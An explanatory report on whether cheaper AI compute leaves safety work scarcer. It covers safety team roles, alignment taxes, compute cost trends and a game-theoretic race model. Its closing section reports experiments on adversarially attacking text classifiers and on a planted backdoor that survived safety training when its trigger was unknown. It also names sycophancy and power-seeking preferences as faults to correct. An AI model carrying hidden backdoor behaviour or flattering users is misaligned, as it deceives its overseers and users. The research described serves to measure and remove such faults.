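# Cheaper Computing, More AI Labs and the Resources Safety Work Needs

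## What a safety team does and why a lab's size matters

An AI safety team works to keep an AI company's models from causing serious harm. Some members test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others build safeguards against such misuse, or research how to make models behave as their makers intend. The best-known teams belong to a few very large companies. One worry in AI governance is that this arrangement depends on AI being expensive. If chips become cheap enough, many more organisations could train powerful models, but most of the newcomers would be small and may lack the money and people for a safety team. Cheaper hardware would then make safety work scarcer while increasing the number of models that need it.

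Whether that follows depends mostly on how the cost of safety work changes with an organisation's size and on how organisations spend their money.

A lab, here, is any organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models, whatever its size. A company that only builds products on someone else's model is not a lab. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters or "weights", so that it learns from data. Running a model means using it to produce answers. Both take compute, which here means chips and hours of chip time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include software and data centres. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time, so a model can fall behind the frontier without changing.

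One hypothetical lab has 40 staff and a yearly budget of $20 million, another has 4,000 staff and $5 billion, and their models are equally capable. Equal capability is a strong assumption, since a lab with 250 times the money will normally have the better model at any given moment. It is more realistic if the small lab finishes its model some years later, on cheaper chips.

A small AI lab is plausible as a business. *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch* (Bort, 2026) reports that Arcee, a US start-up, had about 30 staff. The company spent roughly $20 million training its Trinity model, which The Decoder put at about half of all the venture capital it had raised. However, Arcee compares Trinity with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was well short of the frontier.

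### The work before release

A model's capacity for harm depends on what it can do, whoever trained it, so the two labs have roughly the same jobs to do before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of its procedures under Californian and European law, provides a convenient list of what a large lab commits to doing. The details will change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

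The work starts with threat modelling, in which staff set out the ways the model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI counts any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. It considers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

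Staff then run evaluations, which are systematic tests of what the model can do, and compare the results with tiers the lab set in advance. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Automated tests only approximate this. A low score can rule out a danger, but after a high score the lab needs slower and more expensive evidence to establish whether the danger is real. It can bring in outside evaluators, or specialists who attack the model to find failures (red-teaming). It can also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Most large developers with published safety policies compare test results with thresholds in some such way, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows for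 12 companies.

If the remaining risk is too high, the lab must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also protect the weights from theft, because a thief who has them can run the model outside the lab's control. OpenAI's measures include encryption, approval by several people before anyone gets access, and incident response at all hours. Someone then has to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable, and under what conditions it would stop being so. Monitoring starts at release and goes on for as long as people use the model. (A lab that publishes an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, run and alter, gives up most of that last job, because it cannot see what people do with their copies.)

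In the lab of 4,000, separate units do these jobs. OpenAI has a head of safety systems, a head of preparedness, a chief information security officer, a chief compliance officer and a general counsel, as well as a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations on releases. The preparedness post alone covers threat models, capability evaluations and risk thresholds, according to a job listing that SiliconANGLE (2025) described. Filling those five posts would take one in eight of the small lab's people, not counting anyone to run the tests. More likely, the engineers who trained the model would also test it in the weeks before launch, and a founder would decide whether to release it.

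That is still safety work, but the small lab has no safety team, which in this report means a unit with its own lead and staff whose main job is safety work. Ten engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on testing add up to one full-time equivalent, or one person's full working time, but they are not a safety team. The difference matters when launch dates slip, because nobody in such a lab has safety as their main responsibility. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models partly addresses this. According to ASIS International, it requires providers to assign responsibility for risk at several levels, from the board to the operational teams, and to give the people responsible the staff, money, information and compute they need.

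### Different jobs under one name

"Safety" covers several jobs whose daily work has little in common. Product safety deals with the ordinary failings of a service by filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and protecting users' privacy. Testing for catastrophic misuse checks whether the model would give real help to someone planning mass harm. Alignment research studies how to make models act as humans intend, and much of it concerns models that nobody has built yet.

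In late 2023, OpenAI's Safety Systems team worked on models already in use and its Superalignment team worked on hypothetical superhuman ones, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The company also gave a new Preparedness team the job of evaluating and forecasting catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI has since dissolved Superalignment. The Financial Times reported that the company also disbanded Preparedness in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Anthropic similarly separates its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find out what they can do, from its Alignment and Interpretability teams, which do research.

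Staff counts tend to combine all of this work. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports how Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, described the safety groups at a company with about 200 people in such work. They included guardrails, preparedness, alignment, the people who write the model's rules of conduct, and investigators. A total like that doesn't show how many people test for weapons risks.

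It also hides how differently a lab's size affects these jobs. A lab with fewer users needs less product safety work. The amount of misuse testing needed depends on what the model can do, which by assumption is the same for both invented labs. Alignment research has no natural minimum, since a small lab can do none and read whatever others publish.

### Safety tax, fixed cost and variable cost

A safety tax, often called an "alignment tax", is whatever a lab gives up to make its model safer. Besides money, LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, extra compute and lost performance. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) notes that some technical papers use the term more narrowly, for a loss of reasoning ability. The wider sense is more useful here.

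Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. It can be expressed in money by working out how much extra compute the safer model needs to regain the lost performance. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. A development tax is the researchers' time, compute and paid human feedback that go into making the model safer. The third part is the delay between having a trained model and having one fit to release.

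These parts take up different shares of the budget at small and large labs because some costs are fixed and others are variable. A fixed cost is about the same for a small lab as for a large one, while a variable cost grows with use, as there are more queries to filter and more conversations to monitor. Suppose a decent testing programme costs $5 million a year at any lab. This figure is made up, and real costs vary a great deal with the kind of work. The programme would take 25 percent of the small lab's budget, enough to fund 10 of its 40 people, but only 0.1 percent of the large lab's, enough to fund 4 of its 4,000.

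Add monitoring that costs each lab 2 percent of its budget. If F is the fixed cost, B the budget and v the variable part as a share of the budget, then

share of budget spent on safety = F/B + v

which gives 27 percent for the small lab and 2.1 percent for the large one. The whole gap comes from F/B. With F at $5 million, testing falls below 1 percent of the budget only once the budget passes $500 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the same calculation for a giant lab and arrives at about a thousandth of the cost of a training run.

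Leike thought that most of the development tax was fixed, since making a model safer would have taken a similar effort if the model were ten times smaller or larger. But he added that more expensive models justify bigger teams, so in practice safety spending rises with size. The $5 million is therefore a minimum that large labs can choose to exceed, and the worry about small labs depends heavily on how low that minimum is. If the small lab could get most of the benefit from a $200,000 programme, the share would be 1 percent and there would be little reason to worry.

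Delay is harder to classify. A three-month wait uses up the same fraction of a year's payroll at both labs, but the large lab probably has other models on sale in the meantime, while the small one may have none.

### The argument as a chain

With these pieces the worry can be put as four steps:

1. Hardware gets cheaper, so training a model of a given capability costs less.
2. More labs can afford to train one.
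3. The new labs have small budgets, and all labs, old and new, face harder competition.
4. A smaller proportion of labs keep a safety team.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple picture of the first two steps. It distinguishes large investors who push the frontier forward, secondary actors who spend a good deal on training without trying to lead, and individuals or academics with very little compute. As efficiency improves, a given capability spreads from the large investors to everyone else. The 40-person lab is a secondary actor, and it gets its model after the 4,000-person lab had a similar one.

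Two separate mechanisms connect the third step to the fourth. The fixed cost affects only small labs, while competition could reduce safety spending at large labs as well. Leike argued that if customers can easily switch between similar models, even a 10 percent performance tax might drive too many of them away. When competition leads rivals to cut precautions one after another, the result is usually called a race to the bottom. Either mechanism could operate without the other, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for both.

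This argument could fail at several steps. Cheaper chips may not mean smaller budgets, because labs may buy more chips and spend more in total. The large labs' safety teams could then grow even as small labs enter the field. Safety work may also get cheaper, since evaluations run on the same chips as training and tools carry over from one model to the next. Leike recalled that making a model fit to release took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three. If F and B fall in proportion, F/B stays the same, but if F is mostly the salaries of scarce specialists, it will not fall with the price of chips. Methods that fit into a lab's existing training process also help, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that labs are more likely to adopt a technique when its tax is low.

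The argument is weakest if labs have the money for safety work but choose not to spend it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that very few organisations have the resources for comprehensive evaluations, "or the will to allocate the necessary resources". Even at the richest lab, safety research competes for chips with serving customers and building stronger models, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains, so each chip-hour used for safety is taken from one of the other two. If labs' priorities keep safety teams small, cheaper hardware is not the main cause, and giving small labs money for testing would not help much.

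### What "scarcer" can mean

If the chain holds and safety work becomes scarcer, that could mean that fewer people do it in total, that they make up a smaller share of all lab staff, or that a smaller share of labs have a safety team. These measures can move in different directions. In the invented example below, an industry starts with five large labs of 4,000 people, each with 100 safety staff. The large labs then grow to 5,000 people and 110 safety staff each, and 45 labs of 40 people join them. Five of the new labs each set up a safety team of two.

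| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All lab staff | 20,000 | 26,800 |
| Safety staff | 500 | 560 |
| Safety staff as a share of all staff | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Labs with a safety team | 5 of 5 | 10 of 50 |

The number of safety staff has risen by 12 percent, but their share of the workforce has fallen slightly, and the share of labs with a safety team has fallen from 100 percent to 20 percent. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that the industry is taking safety more seriously, or either of the other two to argue that it is taking safety less seriously.

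Which figure matters most depends on where one expects the harm to come from. If a single untested model could do great damage, the share of labs with a safety team matters more. If the main problem is that nobody yet knows how to align very capable models, the total matters more, because a result from one lab can help all the others. The share of staff is a rough guide to whether safety work is keeping up with labs' other work. The share of labs counts a lab with a weak model the same as a lab at the frontier, even though forty labs without a safety team are a concern only to the extent that their models can do something dangerous.

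## How cheaper hardware changes who can train a model

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls every year, and this is the cost that small labs mostly care about. But a lab that wants to lead has to train the most capable model of the day, and that keeps getting more expensive because the leading labs increase their spending faster than chips get cheaper.

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, doubling about every 20 months. The cost of frontier training has grown 3.5-fold a year and the compute used fivefold. These figures roughly fit together, since spending 3.5 times as much on chips with 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys 5.2 times the compute. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that costs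 had grown more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

The gains behind the chip figure were uneven. Epoch AI found gains of only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The chip figure also measures purchase prices, whereas many labs rent. Even Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Rents may not fall as fast as purchase prices.

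Better software, meaning better training methods and data, also reduces the compute that a given capability requires, but nobody knows by how much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold reduction each year, with a range from no reduction to fiftyfold. Epoch AI has used a figure of threefold, and in February 2026 one of its researchers gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI explains that the rate is hard to measure because labs often don't disclose their training compute, and because models soon score so high on any one benchmark that it stops being useful for comparisons over long periods.

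### A $100 million model, three years on

Suppose the compute for a training run costs $100 million today. In a year, better chips alone would cut the cost to $100 million ÷ 1.49, or $67 million. If the same capability also needs only a sixth of the compute by then, the cost falls to about $11 million. Each further year at these rates would divide the cost by 1.49 × 6, or roughly 9. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of software progress, and its last row gives the leading model's cost.

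| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips only | $100m | $67m | $45m | $30m |
| Chips, and software at 3× a year | $100m | $22m | $5.0m | $1.1m |
| Chips, and software at 6× a year | $100m | $11m | $1.3m | $140,000 |
| Chips, and software at 10× a year | $100m | $6.7m | $450,000 | $30,000 |
| Leading model, cost growing 3.5× a year | $100m | $350m | $1.2bn | $4.3bn |

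At the sixfold rate, a start-up like Arcee, which spent about $20 million on its Trinity model, could afford the run after one year. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. After two years the run would cost less than half of that, so charities and groups of universities could pay for it. After three years a single research group with a good grant could pay for it too. At the threefold rate, non-profits couldn't afford the run until the third year.

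The top row, where chips are the only source of savings, is the most relevant to concerns about hardware. In that case, the cost of the $100 million run would take almost six years to fall to $10 million. In the sixfold row, chips account for less than a fifth of the decline, measured in halvings of cost. Capabilities would therefore keep spreading quickly even if chip prices stopped falling.

The lowest costs in the table are probably too low. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some software improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. For a run of 10^16 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation), ten years of software progress might cut costs only by a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from hardware. An earlier estimate put a decade of software progress at a factor of 22,000. Commercial runs are many millions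 of times larger than 10^16 FLOP, so the shortfall for a real small lab should be much smaller, but the lab would still gain less from the same methods than a leader.

### More access for small labs, more performance for large ones

The idea that cheap hardware helps small projects is older than today's language models. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if chips kept improving while the software for human-level AI was still missing. Once someone wrote that software, there would already be enough cheap hardware to run it fast or in many copies, so the arrival of human-level AI could be abrupt. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that abundant hardware can partly make up for weaker software, which narrows the gap between large and small projects. That would be bad if large projects are more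 likely to work out how to control AI.

Since then, the leading labs have used cheaper hardware to train bigger models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes this with two effects, which its authors adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested in training compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better software improves f_a. Either way, a lab can reach the same p with a smaller i, which is the access effect. A lab that keeps i the same gets a higher p, which is the performance effect.

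Both effects come from the same improvement, so small labs can reach last year's best capability without catching up with the leader. The leader's advantage grows if it also raises its investment, but shrinks on tasks where performance can't get much better. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on the task since then has brought almost no improvement.

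A dangerous capability would usually reach the leading labs first, which gives society time to prepare before smaller labs develop it. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that leading labs use this time to warn governments and build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This approach only works if the leading lab's tests reveal the capability. It may not work in biology, where a weaker model could design a toxic agent that a stronger one cannot find a cure for. A small lab could also develop a dangerous capability first, because some specialised models need very little compute. Training the protein-structure model AlphaFold, for example, took about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

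### How long the delay lasts

The measured rates allow a rough estimate of that delay. Suppose a leader spends L on the run that first reaches a capability, a smaller lab can spend S, and the cost of the capability falls by a factor of g each year. Then

delay in years = ln(L/S) / ln(g)

A lab with $10 million can match a model that cost the leader $1 billion about 2.1 years later if software improves sixfold a year, or about 3.1 years later if it improves threefold. With cheaper chips alone, the delay would be more than 11 years. If the leader keeps multiplying its spending by 3.5 each year while the smaller lab's budget stays flat, the delay for the newest capabilities grows by about seven months a year, assuming sixfold software improvement.

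Actual followers have caught up faster than the formula predicts. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Many of these followers have far less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The formula gives a delay of about a year for a tenfold gap.

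Copying probably explains much of the difference. A lab can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it. If it cut the gap to about threefold, the formula would give around six months, close to what the index shows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* goes further, estimating that the compute needed to match an existing capability halves every two months.

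Benchmarks may overstate how capable the trailing labs' models are, because labs can tune distilled models to the tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was still six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The release does not refute Amodei, because his estimate and the benchmarks measure different things.

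Moonshot and MiniMax are also much richer than the 40-person lab with a $20 million budget. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent money on compute at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, about 2,000 times that lab's whole budget. If the small lab copies nothing, the formula gives it a delay of about three and a half years. It could avoid most of the wait by starting from someone else's open-weight model. For example, Llama-SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages, started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and took about 76,000 chip-hours of further training, which would cost roughly $150,000 at $2 an hour.

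### What the low-cost figures leave out

The best-known evidence that small budgets are enough comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report says this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster, which had 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At Epoch AI's 2024 price of $28,000 for the closely related H100, that many chips would cost $57 million.

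Trial runs can cost far more than the final one. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 12 percent of MiniMax's research compute in 2025, excluding its video models, and that OpenAI's share was similar. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows its share, but if it were the same, the company's research compute would cost about $46 million, compared with $5.6 million for the final run. At that share, the $1.3 million run in the table would require a $10 million research programme, half the yearly budget of the 40-person lab. That lab could save on experiments by following published recipes, but Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

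Other low cost figures are similarly incomplete. News reports put the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. In *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, Lv (2025) reports that the chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and that research and experiments were a major part of the cost. MiniMax's figure of $0.53 million for its M1 model covers only the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error.

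For this reason, *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a timeline instead of a single dollar figure. To choose the value of one setting, the team tried four values at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took almost 37,000 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at DeepSeek's rental rate.

The low figures are still useful for estimating the cost of repeating a known training method, but much less useful for estimating the cost of running a lab that can develop a new one. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models.

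### How many models, and how many labs

If training keeps getting cheaper for everyone, the number of models above any fixed level of compute should rise, while the number near the top should stay fairly steady. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this pattern in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the world's total AI compute, assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

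| | April 2025 (estimated count) | End of 2026 (forecast) | End of 2028 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The brackets show 90 percent intervals. The lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is the one used in the European Union's AI Act. By contrast, the median forecast is for only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 that are within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a similar pattern, with over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 but only about 11 near the largest run that year. The estimate of 11 is uncertain, since Epoch AI's alternative scenarios give 3 and 56.

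Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their intervals. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. They also assumed that more developers would train at the largest scale, which is part of what we want to find out.

Neither forecast estimates the number of labs. Epoch AI lists 33 models, up to about mid-2025, that are estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP in training. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from 60 labs. That is probably an overestimate, because labs that stay in business keep adding models.

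Counts like these also leave out efficient labs. DeepSeek is not on the list. Epoch AI estimates that training its R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, yet R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. As software improves, more models will exceed a given capability with less than a given amount of compute.

### Shortages, power and the cost of serving users

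The leading group may well stay small. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Large buyers can also get better prices. Google designs its own chips, and Epoch AI's figures imply that they deliver about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, although part of that gap exists because the data counts Google's chips at cost and Nvidia's at the sale price.

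These barriers apply mainly to labs that want to lead. Shortages also hurt smaller labs by raising the price of renting chips. A long shortage could cancel the 49 percent yearly gain from better chips, but not the gains from better software, which it may encourage. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not simply add compute, so it had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

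Serving users is also expensive, but the cost per query at a given level of quality is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. A lab that publishes its model's weights can also let others run the model for users.

Smaller labs can find customers without having the best model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

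## What cheaper computing does to a lab's spending on safety

When the price of chips halves, a lab can do the same safety work for half the money. It can also train a stronger model, which may need more safety work. We can't tell by intuition which effect is larger, even if the number of labs stays the same.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) formally models this choice. Earlier models of AI races mostly took each lab's capabilities as given. In this model, labs have to buy their capabilities, so the price of compute affects what they do.

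### A race for one prize

The players are labs competing for a single prize, such as the market for a new kind of AI. Each lab buys compute at a price r per unit and chooses how much to use for safety (x) and how much for performance (y). All labs choose at the same time. Two production functions turn compute into performance p and safety s:

p = B · y^β

s = A · x^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β describe the returns to compute for safety and performance. With β = ½, for example, a lab needs four times the compute to double its performance. The exponent θ sets the size of the safety tax. If performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same, s falls by about θ percent. θ could be low or even negative where customers only want safe products. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, since few people would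 buy a capable but dangerous one.

The quantity s is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster. Odds of 19 to 1 mean a 5 percent chance of disaster. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause one, so the probability σ that no lab does is the product of s/(1 + s) across the labs. Two labs at 5 percent each give σ = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the total risk is 9.75 percent. In an alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

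A lab's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance of all labs. A lab with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. Its expected payoff is

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

The prize is worth 1, and the winner collects it only if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every lab loses d, whether or not it won. Each lab pays for its compute whatever happens.

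The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no lab can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In general, no simple formula gives this equilibrium, so Jensen and colleagues wrote a program that starts from a guess, finds each lab's best reply to the others' last choices, and repeats until the choices stop changing. They used the program to test their claims on a finite set of parameter values, but did not prove that the claims hold in general.

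### The condition on price

Substituting the first production function into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ) · x^α · y^(−θβ)

If the price halves and a lab keeps spending the same money in the same proportions, x and y both double and s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). The lab becomes safer if α is greater than θβ and more dangerous if it is smaller. To keep s constant, the lab must increase safety compute in proportion to y^(θβ/α). If that exponent is above 1, the lab must devote an ever larger share of its compute to safety as its models improve.

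Labs may also divide their money differently once the price changes. For two identical labs, let h = 1/(1 + s) be the chance that each causes a disaster. A lab buys more compute of each kind until the last dollar spent brings in only a dollar, which gives

rx = α(½ + d)σh

ry = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d)h]

The left-hand sides are the sums of money spent on safety and on performance. The price does not appear on the right, so at a given level of risk a lab wants to spend the same money whatever chips cost. If the price halved and the labs adjusted enough to bring risk back to its old level, they would be spending the old sums and getting twice as much compute for both safety and performance. But s would then differ from its old value by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), so risk could not be at its old level. The labs' adjustment can therefore reduce the effect of a price change but not cancel it.

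More expensive compute therefore makes identical labs safer if and only if θβ > α. The paper's abstract describes this a little loosely as performance scaling faster than safety, because when α and β are equal, both kinds of work have the same returns to compute and the result depends on whether θ is above 1. One sentence in the introduction gives the opposite condition, that a higher price helps when safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending. This must be a mistake, because it contradicts the equations, the abstract and a later sentence in the same paragraph. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, is also consistent with the equations.

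### What happens when the price halves

Suppose two identical labs follow these formulas with α = β = ½ and d = 1, so that each lab loses as much from a disaster as the prize is worth. The value of A gives each lab a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster at the start. The price of compute then halves.

| | θ = ½ (low safety tax) | θ = 2 (high safety tax) |
|---|---|---|
| Total disaster risk before | 9.75% | 9.75% |
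| After, if labs spend as before | 8.3% | 13.4% |
| After, once labs adjust | 8.75% | 10.8% |
| Safety compute | 1.8 times as much | 2.2 times as much |
| Performance compute | 2.1 times as much | 1.7 times as much |
| Safety's share of spending | 26% → 24% | 43% → 50% |

With the low tax, doubling both kinds of compute would raise each lab's odds from 19 to 22.6. The labs then move some money to performance, which lowers the odds to about 21.3. With the high tax, the same doubling would cut the odds to 13.4. The labs respond by spending more on safety and less on performance, which raises the odds to 17, still lower than at the start.

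Labs spend a smaller share of their money on safety in the case where the world gets safer, and a larger share in the case where it gets more dangerous. Judging these labs by that share would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases, which is a problem for proposals to reserve a fixed share of compute for safety.

The prize is fixed in this example, and total spending hardly changes in the first column. Real labs have greatly increased their spending while chips got cheaper, presumably because they expect to earn more. The model still applies, since only the ratio of the compute price to the prize matters. Doubling both the prize and the cost of a disaster has the same effect on risk as halving the price of compute. A boom in AI revenue would then push risk in the same direction as cheaper chips.

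### Discounts for a single lab

Labs don't all pay the same price for computing. Google makes its own chips, and cloud companies give chosen partners discounts, as Microsoft has done for OpenAI. Jensen and colleagues therefore also asked what happens when only one lab gets a discount.

If the discount is large enough, the risk of disaster falls as close to zero as one likes, provided that the labs lose something in a disaster. The rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured lab can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety. But unless θ is low, a modest discount mostly leads to a stronger and less safe model, so risk may rise before it falls. The result also depends on the prize being fixed. A lab that values better models for their own sake, or earns more the better they are, would keep improving them even without rivals.

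The safest choice is less clear if the discount is only moderate, such as half price, and one lab gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute. When any lab can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is safer to help the weaker lab, because helping the leader would widen the gap and tempt the weaker lab to cut corners. When θ is higher, it is safer to help the leader, who can then ease off a little, but when θ is very high, it is best to help neither. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is safer than helping the weaker lab whenever θ is above −1, which covers almost any realistic case.

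This is an argument against giving small labs cheap compute as a safety measure, at least where the safety tax is high. The discount would bring those labs closer to the leaders and intensify the race.

The model only partly supports giving the more cautious lab a discount on computing. Suppose one lab correctly estimates how hard safety is, its rival thinks it is easier, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, the cautious lab should get the discount. If the rival is only somewhat too optimistic, it can be safer to give the discount to the rival. When the labs differ instead in how bad they expect a disaster to be, it is often better to help the less cautious one, because it takes large risks when it falls behind, while a cautious lab sacrifices less safety to catch up.

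*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for labs that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### How safety results scale with compute

The results so far all depend on α, β and θ, and the evidence on performance is much better than the evidence on safety. Bengio and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in training compute tends to bring a predictable improvement on technical measures, a pattern that has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But commercial success is closer than these measures to what wins the prize in the model. OpenAI, for example, discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the trend predicted.

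Jensen and colleagues had little evidence about safety in 2023 and assumed a similar power law for it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures more directly how the effort needed to hold a model to a fixed safety target grows with the model's size N. If that effort grows as a power of N, and the lab's budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means that safety takes up a shrinking share of the budget. This is nearly the same test as whether θβ/α is below 1.

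The first measurement used public data behind *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). In those experiments, researchers altered inputs to fool language models that sort text, for instance into spam and not spam, then retrained the models on these attacks, round after round. Canale found that the compute needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10 percent grew as N^0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. As a share of the compute originally used to train the model, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

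In a second study Canale fine-tuned models of the Qwen family, with up to 72 billion parameters, to correct four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Growth of the compute needed | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | N^−0.05 | Slower |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | N^0.48 | Slower |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | N^0.89 | Undetermined |
| A planted hidden behaviour (a "backdoor") | No usable estimate | Undetermined |

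There are good reasons not to extrapolate these exponents to frontier models, about which Canale makes no claim, even though at face value they suggest that cheaper compute makes labs safer. The exponents rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale also proves that if total effort is a sum of several power laws, measurements on small models underestimate how fast effort grows in large ones, because the fastest-growing risk eventually dominates. Finally, a more capable model can do more damage each time it fails, so danger can rise even if the failure rate stays fixed.

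The backdoor shows a different kind of limit, which is that more compute is of little use to a lab that doesn't know what it is looking for. Canale could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples when the trigger was known. When the trigger was unknown, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes.

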